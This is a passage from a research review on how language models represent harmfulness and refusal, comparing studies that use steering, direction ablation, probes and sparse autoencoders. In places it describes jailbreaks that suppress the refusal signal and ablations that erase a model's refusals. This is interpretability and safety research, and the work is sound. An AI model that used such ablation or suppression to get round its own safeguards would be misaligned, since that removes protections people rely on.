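The two signals can also change separately in practice. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its harmfulness signal. They used that signal to build a detector, which correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Qwen2 therefore held information about harm that its own refusals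 didn't use. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the two directions are separable, but it describes jailbreaks as suppressing both and proposes further training to couple them.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model can decline a request for reasons unrelated to harm. It may lack an ability or necessary information, or the question may assume it is human, such as one about its childhood. Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concerned safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and professional advice from an unqualified source. Four concerned requests that treated the model as human, needed an unsupported ability, were incomplete or had no definite answer. The last came from XSTest, the set of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them.

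Each category's direction was the difference between Gemma's mean activations, just before the reply, on 32 prompts it should decline and 32 it should answer. Directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Directions computed from different samples of prompts in the same category had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so noise can't explain the differences between categories.

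The directions form two groups. Those for hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice have an average cosine of 0.81 with one another, but only 0.48 with those for the four kinds of refusal that don't involve harm. The 0.48 isn't good evidence that refusing a crime resembles asking for missing information, because ten of the 11 directions use harmless prompts from the same pool. This is the common-baseline problem from the previous section, and under the simplest assumptions it alone gives unrelated directions a cosine of 0.5.

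Much of the apparent 0.48 is probably an effect of the harmless pool. The XSTest direction, which has its own harmless prompts, has cosines from −0.06 to 0.24 with the four kinds that don't involve harm, with an average of 0.12. The general safety direction from WildGuardMix, the dataset that supplied the harmless pool, averages 0.24 with the same four, and its harmful and harmless prompts have the same source.

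The shared harmless pool explains less of the similarity between harms. The XSTest direction has a cosine of 0.72 with crime and 0.61 with hate speech, though only about 0.4 with inappropriate topics and unqualified advice. The highest figure in the study, 0.92 between hate speech and crime, is weaker evidence because both sets of prompts come from the same benchmark and share the harmless pool. Sharing the pool mostly makes directions look more alike, so it barely weakens Joad and colleagues' main conclusion that the directions differ, but it does weaken the case that refusals for unrelated reasons have a common core.

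### Steering, ablation and the reasons a model gives

Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction and measured how often they refused harmful and harmless requests. They report nearly identical trade-offs between the two across directions. At the main strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of harmless ones, whichever direction they used. This is weak evidence for a common control, because any directions that make a model refuse almost everything will look alike. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the trade-off curves remain distinguishable at moderate strengths.

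The table gives Gemma's results for the eight kinds of request with the clearest reasons for declining. The first column of figures shows refusals of harmless prompts when Joad and colleagues steered at just under a third of the main strength. The second shows how many requests of each kind the model still refused after they ablated a single direction derived from safety prompts. The last shows the most common reason for refusing under strong steering.

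| Kind of request | Harmless prompts refused under moderate steering | Still refused after ablation | Most common reason under strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 65% | 0% | safety or ethics (72%) |
| Help with crimes | 66% | 0% | safety or ethics (88%) |
| Inappropriate topics | 60% | 0% | safety or ethics (100%) |
| Unqualified advice | 82% | 6% | safety or ethics (100%) |
| Treating the model as human | 38% | 45% | inability (100%) |
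| Unsupported ability | 38% | 45% | inability (100%) |
| No determinate answer | 40% | 45% | inability (92%) |
| Incomplete request | 38% | 34% | unclear request (76%) |

At moderate strength, every direction made Gemma refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the share of harmless prompts it refused ranged from 38% to 82%. The trade-offs become similar again if we let the strengths differ. With the direction for treating the model as human at double the moderate strength, Gemma refused 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. With the crime direction at moderate strength, it refused 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones.

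The steering formula above suggests why. These two directions have a cosine of 0.41, so steering with the first takes about 2.4 times the strength to move an activation as far along the second as steering with the second itself would. This rough calculation supports a single trade-off better than the figures from strong steering do. Some of the common effect may still come from the shared pool of harmless prompts, since adding any of these directions moves activations away from that pool.

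The ablation results are the most direct evidence that harms share an output. Removing one safety direction eliminated Gemma's refusals for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics, and nearly eliminated them for unqualified advice. Llama and Qwen still refused at most 11% of requests in any of these four categories. Gemma's refusals for other reasons persisted more often, which suggests that they depend partly on something else. The comparison is less reliable for Llama and Qwen because Joad and colleagues selected the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour and reused them for the other two models.

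Ablating directions from one kind of refusal was much less effective. The hate speech direction reversed 0.4% of Gemma's refusals on a mixed test, and the crime direction, the best of the 11 on Gemma, reversed 14%. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal has several components. Some of the weakness may come from the ablation formula. Partial alignment is enough for steering, but removing a direction with a cosine of 0.7 to the one that controls refusal leaves half the signal.

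The paper contrasts these poor results with those of a direction mixed evenly from all 11 kinds. In its detailed results, that direction reversed an average of 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen. The main text gives higher figures of 81%, 70% and 87%, but the detailed results attribute those to other mixtures of prompts. The evenly mixed direction still beats most of the single-kind directions, but its lower averages are weaker support for a core common to all 11.

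The directions also changed how the models refused. When steered along the direction for treating the model as human, Gemma explained that it was an AI and could not act in the world, even when the request was about stealing from an old woman. An incomplete-request direction made it say that it didn't understand. But all four harm directions in the table led mainly to the same kind of explanation, about safety or ethics. There were hints of finer differences. For example, the advice direction produced a disclaimer that the model was not a lawyer. Overall, refusal styles differed much more between "I shouldn't" and "I can't" than between one harm and another.

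Some of these differences could be due to topic. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts used to compute a direction, keeping the subject the same but changing the reason for declining. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of replies citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three modestly shifted replies toward the intended reason and two didn't. The reason for refusing therefore has some effect apart from topic, but the effect was large in only one of the six tests.

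Another of their checks suggests that the "refusal direction" also contains a good deal of information about harm, even just before the reply. They compared harmless prompts that Gemma wrongly refused with harmless prompts that it answered. If their main direction, computed from refused harmful prompts, represented refusal alone, this comparison should have produced a similar direction. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the reference prompts. Zhao and colleagues, working with different models, found a cleaner division between harm and refusal, with wrongly refused harmless prompts close to other refusals just before the reply.

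### Features shared between harms

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to rank the features most associated with each of the 11 kinds of refusal. They describe a core of features common to all 11, along with specialised ones, whose labels included "targeted abuse generation" for hate speech and "crime how-to requests" for crime. Steering with the top ten features for any one kind raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, much as the original directions did. Steering with random features had much weaker effects.

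The size of the core is doubtful. The paper reports that, in one layer, 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. But it also reports counts as low as 767 for pairs of kinds, and any feature shared by all 11 must also be shared by every pair. A list of 1,000 may also be too long to be informative. Steering worked best with about ten features, and the paper describes lower-ranked features as noisy. An autoencoder activates few features on any one token, so much of each list may be features that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

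Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, took the seven CatQA harm categories that their models refused most reliably and found the 20 features that mattered most for refusal in each. In Gemma-2-2B, seven of the 20 features were common to every category. In Llama-3.1-8B, ten were.

Suppressing the features common to all seven categories weakened refusal more than suppressing category-specific features did, even those from the category being tested. In Llama, suppressing only the category-specific features had little effect. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the category-specific features represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs, and act through the common ones, which are closer to the decision to comply.

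They tested this order by suppressing features for harm and measuring the refusal features later in the network. Activity in the refusal features fell by about half in both models, compared with 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama when they suppressed random features. The probability that the reply began with "I", as in "I am sorry", fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Suppressing random features reduced it by no more than 0.06. This is causal evidence that signals about harm feed a later refusal signal, and the lists for the seven categories suggest that different harms share much of that later signal.

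The proportion of features that different harms share is harder to estimate, because the search favoured shared features. Before ranking the features, Yeo and colleagues kept only the ten in each layer that aligned best with one overall refusal direction. A feature for privacy violations, for example, would have been excluded if it pointed in a different direction. To measure how much the concepts of different harms overlap, a study would have to start from the harms themselves.

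## How much of each harm concept is general harmfulness

Researchers can find out how much of a harm concept is general by computing a direction for each harm and splitting it into a part shared by all harms and a part specific to that harm. Two studies of tuned models have taken this approach, and their main results seem to conflict. Shah and colleagues found that the directions for 55 harms, from racial hate to tax planning, were almost parallel, which suggests that the specific parts are tiny. Park and colleagues subtracted the shared part from 11 harm directions and found that some of the remainders could still make a model call a harmless request harmful.

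### 55 probes and one axis

Shah and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they trained one probe per CatQA subcategory to distinguish ten prompts in that subcategory from ten Alpaca prompts. They trained the probes on the output of the model's attention components, before it is added to the residual stream, because probes did slightly better there. Each probe multiplies the activation by a list of weights, which they used as the direction for that subcategory.

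They then asked how many dimensions the 55 directions occupy. A singular value decomposition finds orthogonal axes and orders them by how much of the directions' total squared length lies along each. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the amount along axis $k$, the effective rank is the smallest number of axes, $K$, that captures a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,\bigl(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2\bigr)$$

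At a 95% threshold, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second to last. Qwen2-7B was similar, but its effective rank fell to 1 only at lower thresholds.

Even if we take a rank of 1 at face value, the model can still represent different harms differently. In the imagined model with three numbers, suppose the harm direction is (6, 2, 0) for bombs and (6, 0, 2) for addresses, where the 6 is the general warning. One axis then captures exactly 95% of the total squared length, so the effective rank is 1, but the second and third numbers still separate the two requests perfectly.

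There is little sign, however, that the remaining 5% in Llama reflects the type of harm. Shah and colleagues used an algorithm to group the 55 directions by similarity, then compared the groups with CatQA's 11 categories. If the directions differed by type of harm, we might expect the algorithm to group ransomware with spyware. The agreement score, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072.

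The probes also responded to many of the same words. Shah and colleagues list the ten highest-scoring words for the weapons probe at layer 16 and for the data theft probe at layer 19. Nine words are on both lists, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". Those words have no obvious connection to weapons, data theft or even harm in general.

### Could the method produce the low rank?

As shown earlier, comparing every harm with the same harmless prompts can make unrelated harms look alike. The choice of baseline can also determine whether two concepts seem related. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent harm to themselves, found a cosine of 0.77 between a pain direction and negative emotion when both used neutral text as the baseline. The cosine was 0.14 when both used a pool of control sentences that included negative emotion. That pool removes most of what unpleasant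 subjects have in common, which neutral text leaves in.

A shared baseline doesn't necessarily reduce the effective rank to 1. The four harm directions from Joad and colleagues also share a harmless pool, but their average cosine is 0.81, so one axis would capture only about 86% of their squared length.

The gap between CatQA and Alpaca may be unusually large for reasons unrelated to harm, since CatQA consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, describes a similar problem with AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and Alpaca prompts almost never do, so a classifier that looked only at the final punctuation scored above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before measuring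 anything else.

Final punctuation would affect Shah and colleagues' probes less because they read every token, but differences in phrasing could affect all 55 probes. Using another general set of harmless prompts might not help, since Wang and colleagues found that probes relied heavily on wording whether the harmless prompts came from Alpaca or from Dolly, a similar collection.

Results on new data fit this explanation. Shah and colleagues combined their 55 probes into one detector that labels a prompt harmful if any probe does. They tested it on HarmBench and on school mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 0.65, where guessing would score about 0.5. The individual probes averaged 0.90 on held-out data from the original sources.

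Small samples have two opposing effects. Each harm has its own ten prompts, whose peculiarities make the directions look less alike. All 55 directions share the same ten harmless prompts, whose peculiarities make the directions look more alike. If harmful and harmless prompts differed only by chance, these effects would be equally large, and differences in means would have an expected cosine of 0.5. Sampling error alone therefore can't explain an average cosine of about 0.95.

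Using only ten prompts per harm limits how small a difference the study could detect. Joad and colleagues' repeated estimates of a single category, from 32 prompts each, had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99 with one another. If the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of prompts, samples of ten would give about 0.88 to 0.97. So the 55 harms look roughly as similar to one another as repeated measurements of a single harm would. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and methods, but it suggests that ten prompts are too few to measure the part specific to each harm when the contrast with Alpaca creates such a large common part.

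### What survives when a direction is gone

When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe, average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, so a single direction per harm evidently doesn't contain everything that separates CatQA prompts from Alpaca prompts. The new directions were less alike than the originals, with an effective rank of 1 in every layer only at a threshold of 84%.

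It is tempting to conclude that each harm has at least two dimensions. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that this doesn't follow. In a simple version of their construction, $S$ measures harm and $N$ measures something unrelated, such as the length of the prompt. Both vary around zero to the same extent. The model stores them as

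$$(S + N,\; N)$$

A probe can recover $S$ exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, which corresponds to the direction $(1, -1)$. Removing that direction leaves only the sum of the two stored numbers, $S + 2N$, which still contains some of $S$. If the values are normally distributed, a new probe could use this sum to predict whether $S$ is positive with about 65% accuracy. Erasing harm completely therefore takes two removals, even though harm is a single number, $S$. If the model had stored the same information as $(S, N)$, one removal would have been enough.

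The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. *LEACE* (2023) shows that preventing every linear probe from detecting a concept requires removing the covariance between the activations and the concept. For a harmful-or-harmless label, this covariance lies along the difference between the mean harmful and mean harmless activations. In the example above, that direction is $(1, 0)$, and removing it leaves only $N$.

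Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means instead of a probe's weights, and classifiers trained afterwards did much worse. In four tuned models with about a billion weights or fewer, the average score fell from close to 1 to 0.60 when the classifier used each number's highest value across the prompt, and to 0.78 when it used the last token of the whole input. The models were smaller than Shah and colleagues' and the prompts were different, but the contrast suggests that Shah and colleagues' new probes succeeded partly because removing a probe's weights is an inefficient way to erase a concept.

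The main axis that the 55 probes share may also have little effect on refusal. When Shah and colleagues ablated it in five layers of Llama, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts rose from 89% to 91%. Removing all 55 directions had the same effect. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found has a far larger effect, but they ablated it in every layer.

### Subtracting general harmfulness

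Park and colleagues avoided many of these problems by using more prompts and the matched pairs described earlier. They studied Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of the 11 CatQA categories, they built 100 pairs, 20 from each subcategory. The difference in means gives a category direction $v_c$. Another 100 pairs, drawn about evenly from all categories, give the general harmfulness direction $v_g$.

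The category residual is what remains of $v_c$ after its overlap with $v_g$ has gone:

$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g, \qquad \hat{v}_g = \frac{v_g}{\|v_g\|}$$

Suppose a category direction has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with general harmfulness. If we draw general harmfulness along the horizontal axis, the category direction is (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the overlap leaves a residual of (0, 0.6), which has 60% of the original length and 36% of the squared length. In general, the residual keeps $1 - \cos^2$ of the squared length, so even a category with a cosine of 0.95 keeps about 10% of its squared length and 31% of its length.

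Even unrelated directions have a positive cosine with their own average, about 0.30 for 11 directions of equal length. A positive cosine with general harmfulness therefore isn't enough to show that the model has a general concept of harm.

Park and colleagues don't report the cosines or the sizes of the residuals, so we can't tell from their study what proportion of the privacy harm concept, for example, is general harmfulness. They tested the effect of adding the residuals to a model's activations.

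The harm-attribution test adapted Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion task, using harmless Alpaca instructions. The researchers added a category residual to the instruction's tokens at every layer and counted how many more answers changed to "Certainly", which in this task means that the instruction could cause harm. In the refusal test, they gave the model harmless instructions without the inversion task, added the residual, and counted replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

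Steering with the residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence caused the largest increases in harm judgements in all three models. The residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the other five, including malware and fraud, had little or no effect. Steering strength was the same for every residual within a model, so these weak results are also a rough control, showing that a disturbance of that size doesn't automatically produce harm judgements.

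Park and colleagues ranked the 11 categories by the size of each effect and compared the rankings between models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two models have the same ranking.

| Models compared | Harm attribution | Induced refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Largely the same residuals make a request seem harmful in each model, but the ones that cause refusal vary more. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen, but ranked only fifth in Llama. One plausible explanation is that the models learned similar concepts of harm from similar text, while their developers used different refusal training. Testing this would require measuring the same directions in the base models. With only 11 categories, the lower correlations are also imprecise, and the 0.59 correlation is compatible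 with true values from about 0 to 0.9.

Within each model, residuals that caused more harm judgements also tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. In Qwen, however, the hate residual raised harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals on only 1.0% of harmless prompts, while the illegal-activity residual raised harm judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals on 7.1%. These refusal rates correspond to one and seven refusals out of 99 prompts, which is a small difference, but the gap in harm judgements is far too large to be chance. The main results also held on a second set of 100 prompts. The contrast supports the finding by Zhao and colleagues that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

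### What the residuals contain

Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals carry harmfulness beyond the subject matter of their category. However, the residuals may instead represent hostility and sexual explicitness, which also vary within the prompt pairs. One hate pair contrasts a post mocking an ethnic group with a post celebrating it, and one adult-content pair contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic one. If adding the residuals makes a harmless request seem hostile or sexual to the model, the model could then judge the request harmful the way it normally judges such content.

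The weak residuals are also hard to interpret, because the subtraction prevents all 11 from pointing towards greater harm. If the general direction is exactly the average of the category directions, the residuals add up to zero. Here they cancel only approximately, because the general direction came from a separate sample of pairs. When they cancel exactly, any harm score that a later layer computes as a weighted sum of the activation must rise for some residuals and fall for others, unless none of them affects it. The experiment could detect rises but not falls, because the models already answered "No" to nearly every harmless request. A weak result for fraud may therefore mean that the average describes fraud well, and that hate and adult content differ more from the average. It doesn't show that the model represents fraud as a neutral topic.

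The steering strength matters too. Park and colleagues rescaled every residual to the same length before adding it, so one with a length of 0.1 in ordinary prompts was added as strongly as one with a length of 0.6. They did this at every layer, so the effect accumulated. Using the same length lets us compare categories, but it doesn't show how much each residual contributes to the model's usual judgement of a harmful request.

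These points partly reconcile the two studies. Shah and colleagues measured how much of each direction was specific to one harm, using a method that probably exaggerated the shared part. Park and colleagues measured the effects of the specific parts after setting them all to the same strength. A specific part could be small in ordinary use and still have a large effect when researchers amplify it.

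### How a specific signal can become a general one

In another experiment, Park and colleagues added a residual at a single layer, at the last token of a harmless instruction, and measured how closely later activations aligned with general harmfulness. The added vector was up to 60% as long as the activation. Most residuals increased the alignment more than five random directions did, even though all the added directions were orthogonal to general harmfulness at the layer where they were added. The effect was usually largest when the vector was added in the middle-to-later layers, and grew with the vector's length.

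Later layers can produce this effect because they combine information from different directions. Suppose an activation has three numbers, for general harm, privacy and everything else, and starts at (0, 0, 4). Adding 3 along the privacy direction gives (0, 3, 4), which still has a cosine of 0 with general harm. If the next layer has learned to treat privacy violations as evidence of harm, it might copy the second number into the first. The activation would then be (3, 3, 4), and its cosine with general harm would rise to 0.51.

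The alignment could also rise without any such computation, because the general harmfulness direction changes from layer to layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that self-harm directions in neighbouring layers of several models had cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, but directions from the first third of a network had average cosines of only 0.14 to 0.38 with those from the last third. The residual stream carries an added vector forward, so a privacy residual that is orthogonal to the general harmfulness direction at layer 10 may already overlap with the one at layer 20.

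The random controls don't rule this out, because a residual computed from harmful prompts might overlap with general harm at some layers, while a random direction will have almost no overlap at any layer. Measuring the cosine between each residual and the general harmfulness directions of later layers would show how much of the rise comes from the change in direction alone.

Orthogonality at one layer is weak evidence that the general and specific parts of a harm concept are independent. Subtracting out the general part guarantees orthogonality, however the model uses the two parts. The result also depends on where researchers read the activations. Llorente-Saguer computed two harm directions at the same layer, one from the highest values across the prompt's tokens and one from the last token of the whole input. They were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of roughly 0.3), so a residual that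 is orthogonal to one can overlap with the other.

The general share of a harm concept may also change from layer to layer as a model processes a request. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracked how far prompts had moved along a single harm direction at each layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the signal began to rise at layer 9 on average for violence, layer 11 for hate speech and cyberattacks, and layer 19 for social stereotypes. The signal for stereotypes also rose less steadily than for any other category, and the paper concludes that one direction is not enough for them. Measured at layer 15, violence might therefore appear to have a large general part and stereotypes almost none.

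The results suggest that most of the residuals would fail the representational independence test from Wollschläger and colleagues if it added directions instead of ablating them. But Park and colleagues didn't ablate the residuals, so their experiment shows that a specific signal can strengthen general harmfulness later in the model, but not that general harmfulness depends on that signal.

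## What changes between the base model and the tuned model

Most of the evidence so far comes from tuned models, so it can't show whether safety training caused the overlap between harms. Researchers have taken the same measurements at many points in the training of one Olmo model, and before and after tuning for a Gemma and a Llama model. A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, provides less direct evidence by distinguishing the tuned model's features that respond to ordinary text from those that respond mainly to chats.

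### Seven harms through the training of Olmo 3

Maruyama and Pace studied 39 checkpoints (saved versions) of the Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights. The earliest is untrained, with random weights. The last four are the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after direct preference optimisation, and the finished chat model.

At each checkpoint, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the seven most common BeaverTails categories: discrimination, drugs and weapons, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. They used 1,000 harmful prompts per direction, with Alpaca prompts as the harmless baseline. They also computed a general harmfulness direction from an equal mix of the seven categories.

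The cosine similarity between each harm and general harmfulness changed sharply during roughly the first thousand training steps, then stayed fairly level for the rest of pretraining, whose first stage alone ran for at least 900,000 steps. The similarities between pairs of harms took longer to settle, but most of the change came before step 100,000. Violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and non-violent crime formed a tight group. Discrimination and hate speech lay somewhat apart from it, and privacy was the clearest outlier. The finished chat model had much the same arrangement.

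Some of this arrangement doesn't depend on learning, because it also appears in the untrained network. A network with random weights still turns each token into its own fixed list of numbers, so prompts that share words produce similar activations. The overlapping labels in BeaverTails also make some categories look alike at every checkpoint.

Similar cues explain the untrained network's near-perfect scores. Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts. Scores for some categories at early checkpoints then fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Violence and privacy kept near-perfect scores even with random weights, so the rewording must have left some other cue in place.

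They also used test sets from Wang and colleagues, in which each harmful prompt has an innocent counterpart with the same structure. The untrained network scored close to chance on these, and scores rose with training. When the innocent prompts were also rephrased, scores were again high at early checkpoints, so sentence structure and formatting were useful cues too. Only the results on structurally matched prompts are good evidence that pretraining taught the model something about harm.

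A control with random labels gives another reason for caution. Over 20 random relabellings of the training prompts, the average score stayed at chance (0.51), but at late checkpoints individual runs could score well above or below chance. A trained model's activations are so well organised that even a random split of the prompts sometimes correlates with a real difference between them.

### The shift at supervised fine-tuning

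The largest single change in the directions came between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version. This change was nearly identical for all seven harms and largely persisted in the finished chat model. Throughout pretraining, the direction for privacy, and to a lesser extent the one for hate speech, had been far from the direction for general harmfulness. Both moved somewhat closer to it after fine-tuning, but the seven directions still didn't converge.

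This is the most direct evidence that tuning enlarges the part that harms share, but a shift in the harmless baseline could produce the same pattern. Recall the earlier formula for directions with a common baseline, and suppose that the harmless average starts as far from the overall mean as the harm averages do. Two unrelated harms then have a cosine of 0.5. Two closely related harms, whose averages have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, score 0.9. Now suppose tuning moves only the harmless average, to one and a half times its original distance:

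| Pair of harms | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Closely related | 0.90 | 0.94 |

A shift in the Alpaca baseline can make an unrelated pair of harms look much more alike, while barely changing a related pair, even if the harms haven't moved. Outliers would then appear to drift towards the group, as privacy and hate speech did. Such a shift is plausible because Alpaca consists of the kind of instruction that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to follow.

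The lengths of the directions could help rule this out, since the baseline shift in the example would make each one about 27% longer. Maruyama and Pace found only minor changes in length between training stages. But they call these changes minor compared with the enormous compression early in pretraining, so a 27% change could still count as minor. Using harmless prompts matched to each category would be a more conclusive test.

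Directions from later checkpoints also controlled refusal better. Maruyama and Pace took directions from six checkpoints and added each to the finished chat model, which normally refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make its output incoherent. Those from about step 100,000 on raised refusals modestly, and those from any tuned checkpoint raised them much more.

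They take this as a sign that tuning made the model more sensitive to harm directions. However, they steered the same chat model every time, so the difference must lie in the directions. Tuning apparently brought the directions closer to whatever triggers refusal. The model's representation of harm might have changed. The later directions might also have contained some refusal signal, because a tuned model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers the Alpaca ones.

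### Sorting prompts into regions

A harm direction summarises a category by its average, so it can't show how individual prompts are arranged. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) instead groups the prompts, using a simple form of clustering that needs no labels.

The method subtracts a common centre from every activation and rescales the result to length one, so that only its direction matters. It then uses the distances between many pairs of activations to set a threshold. To compare the base and tuned models, Rumbelow used the 12th percentile of these distances, so about 12% of pairs were closer together than the threshold.

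The method then processes the activations one at a time. The first becomes the exemplar, or fixed reference point, of a region. Each later activation joins the region of its nearest exemplar if the two are within the threshold. Otherwise, it becomes the exemplar of a new region. The number of regions therefore depends on the data.

The regions also depend on the order in which activations are processed. Suppose three activations lie at angles of 0°, 15° and 30°, and the threshold is 20°. In that order, the activation at 15° joins the region started at 0°, and the one at 30° starts another. If the activation at 15° comes first, the other two join it and there is only one region. The exact boundaries are therefore partly accidental, though Rumbelow found that large, tightly packed regions tended to reappear when the order changed.

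The experiment used 1,176 harmful prompts from five collections and 1,176 harmless ones from Alpaca, all in chat format, and recorded the activation at the last token. Rumbelow used the harmful and harmless labels only after clustering, to find regions that contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. The rows for tuned models give results at the layer that best separated the two kinds of prompt.

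| Result | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts in wholly harmful regions, base model | 2% to 23%, depending on layer | up to 53% |
| Harmful prompts in wholly harmful regions, tuned model | 99% | 100% |
| Wholly harmful regions, tuned model | 37 | 91 |
| Average prompts in each | 31.5 | 12.9 |
| Wholly harmless regions, tuned model | 119 | 68 |
| Average prompts in each | 9.6 | 17.2 |

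Both base models kept some harmful prompts apart from harmless ones, and tuning made the separation almost complete. Smaller regions don't fully explain the difference. Base Llama had 59 regions at one layer, and 38% of harmful prompts fell in regions containing only harmful prompts. Tuned Llama had 65 regions at another layer, and the share was 87%. Vocabulary doesn't explain the difference well either, because clustering the prompts by their words and word pairs put only 27% of harmful prompts in clusters containing no harmless ones.

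Word counts may not capture other cues, such as the full stops that Llorente-Saguer found at the end of every prompt in AdvBench, one of the five collections here. But the base and tuned models received the same prompts, so punctuation could explain the change only if tuning made the models more responsive to it.

The choice of token is a bigger concern. A base model has had little training on chat markers, and it may not gather information about a request at the last one, where a tuned model prepares its reply. Some of the base models' information about harm could therefore have been at earlier tokens, which this experiment didn't measure.

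The separation in the tuned models reflected more than which prompts they were about to refuse. Llama complied with 78 of the harmful prompts, and 75 of those still fell in wholly harmful regions. Gemma complied with 34, of which 32 fell in such regions. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a prompt as harmful and still answer it.

### Did tuning merge the harmful regions?

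A model can separate harmful from harmless prompts almost completely without merging the harms, as in the imagined model with a larger shared part, so we can't infer from near-complete separation that the harms have merged. Orgad and colleagues report a related change in the weights. After tuning, the weights that produce harmful text are easier to separate from the rest.

At the same setting of the method, harmful prompts fell into 37 regions in Gemma and 91 in Llama, so Llama separated them more finely. If tuning had erased the differences between these prompts, they should have fallen into one region or very few.

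These counts don't measure how well a model distinguishes harms in absolute terms, because the threshold depends on all the prompts together. About half of all pairs consist of two harmful prompts or two harmless ones, so if the two groups are far apart, the closest 12% of all pairs will be roughly the closest 24% of these same-group pairs. The more tightly packed group will have more of its pairs inside the threshold, and so fewer and larger regions. Gemma's harmful prompts evidently lay closer together than its harmless ones, while Llama's lay further apart. This difference between the models may come from the safety data their developers used, but the models also differ in size and pretraining.

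Even if a model has many regions, each could mix different harms. One region might contain every request for step-by-step instructions, whether about malware or explosives, and another every request for a persuasive article. Rumbelow's labels distinguish only harmful from harmless prompts, so we can't tell from them whether the model sorts prompts by type of harm. A next step would be to label each prompt by type of harm and check whether a tuned model's regions mix types more than its base model's do.

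There is some evidence that the divisions aren't arbitrary. Rumbelow took the exemplar prompt of each harmful region in Gemma, found the Llama region it fell in, and checked whether that region's exemplar prompt fell in the original Gemma region. Averaged over all pairs of layers, 19% of Gemma's harmful regions passed before tuning and 44% after. The figure for regions of all kinds fell slightly, from 34.5% to 32.4%.

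At the layers with the best separation, 25 of Gemma's 37 harmful regions passed, compared with about three when the prompts were randomly re-paired between the models. If tuning had merged all harmful prompts into one category, we wouldn't expect models from different families to divide them so similarly. But the shared divisions could still follow topic or phrasing, so this is better evidence against a complete merger than for separate moral concepts.

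### A refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The studies of Olmo, Gemma and Llama compare activations at different stages but don't show how a specific harm leads to a refusal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to estimate how features in one layer affect features in later ones. They then graphed the features that contributed to a particular word in a reply.

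One prompt asks Claude for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product alone, but it refuses to advertise the combination because mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. No word in the prompt is harmful by itself, so the model has to combine the words with facts about chemistry to detect the danger.

Claude usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from the word "I". In the order in which the model computes them, the main steps were:

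1. Features for "bleach", "ammonia" and cleaning respond to the words of the prompt, while others register that a human is making a request of an assistant.
2. The chemical features activate a group that represents the danger of mixing these products.
3. That group, together with the features for a human request, activates features for harmful requests in general.
4. The general features activate a group for refusing, which in turn promotes the opening "I".

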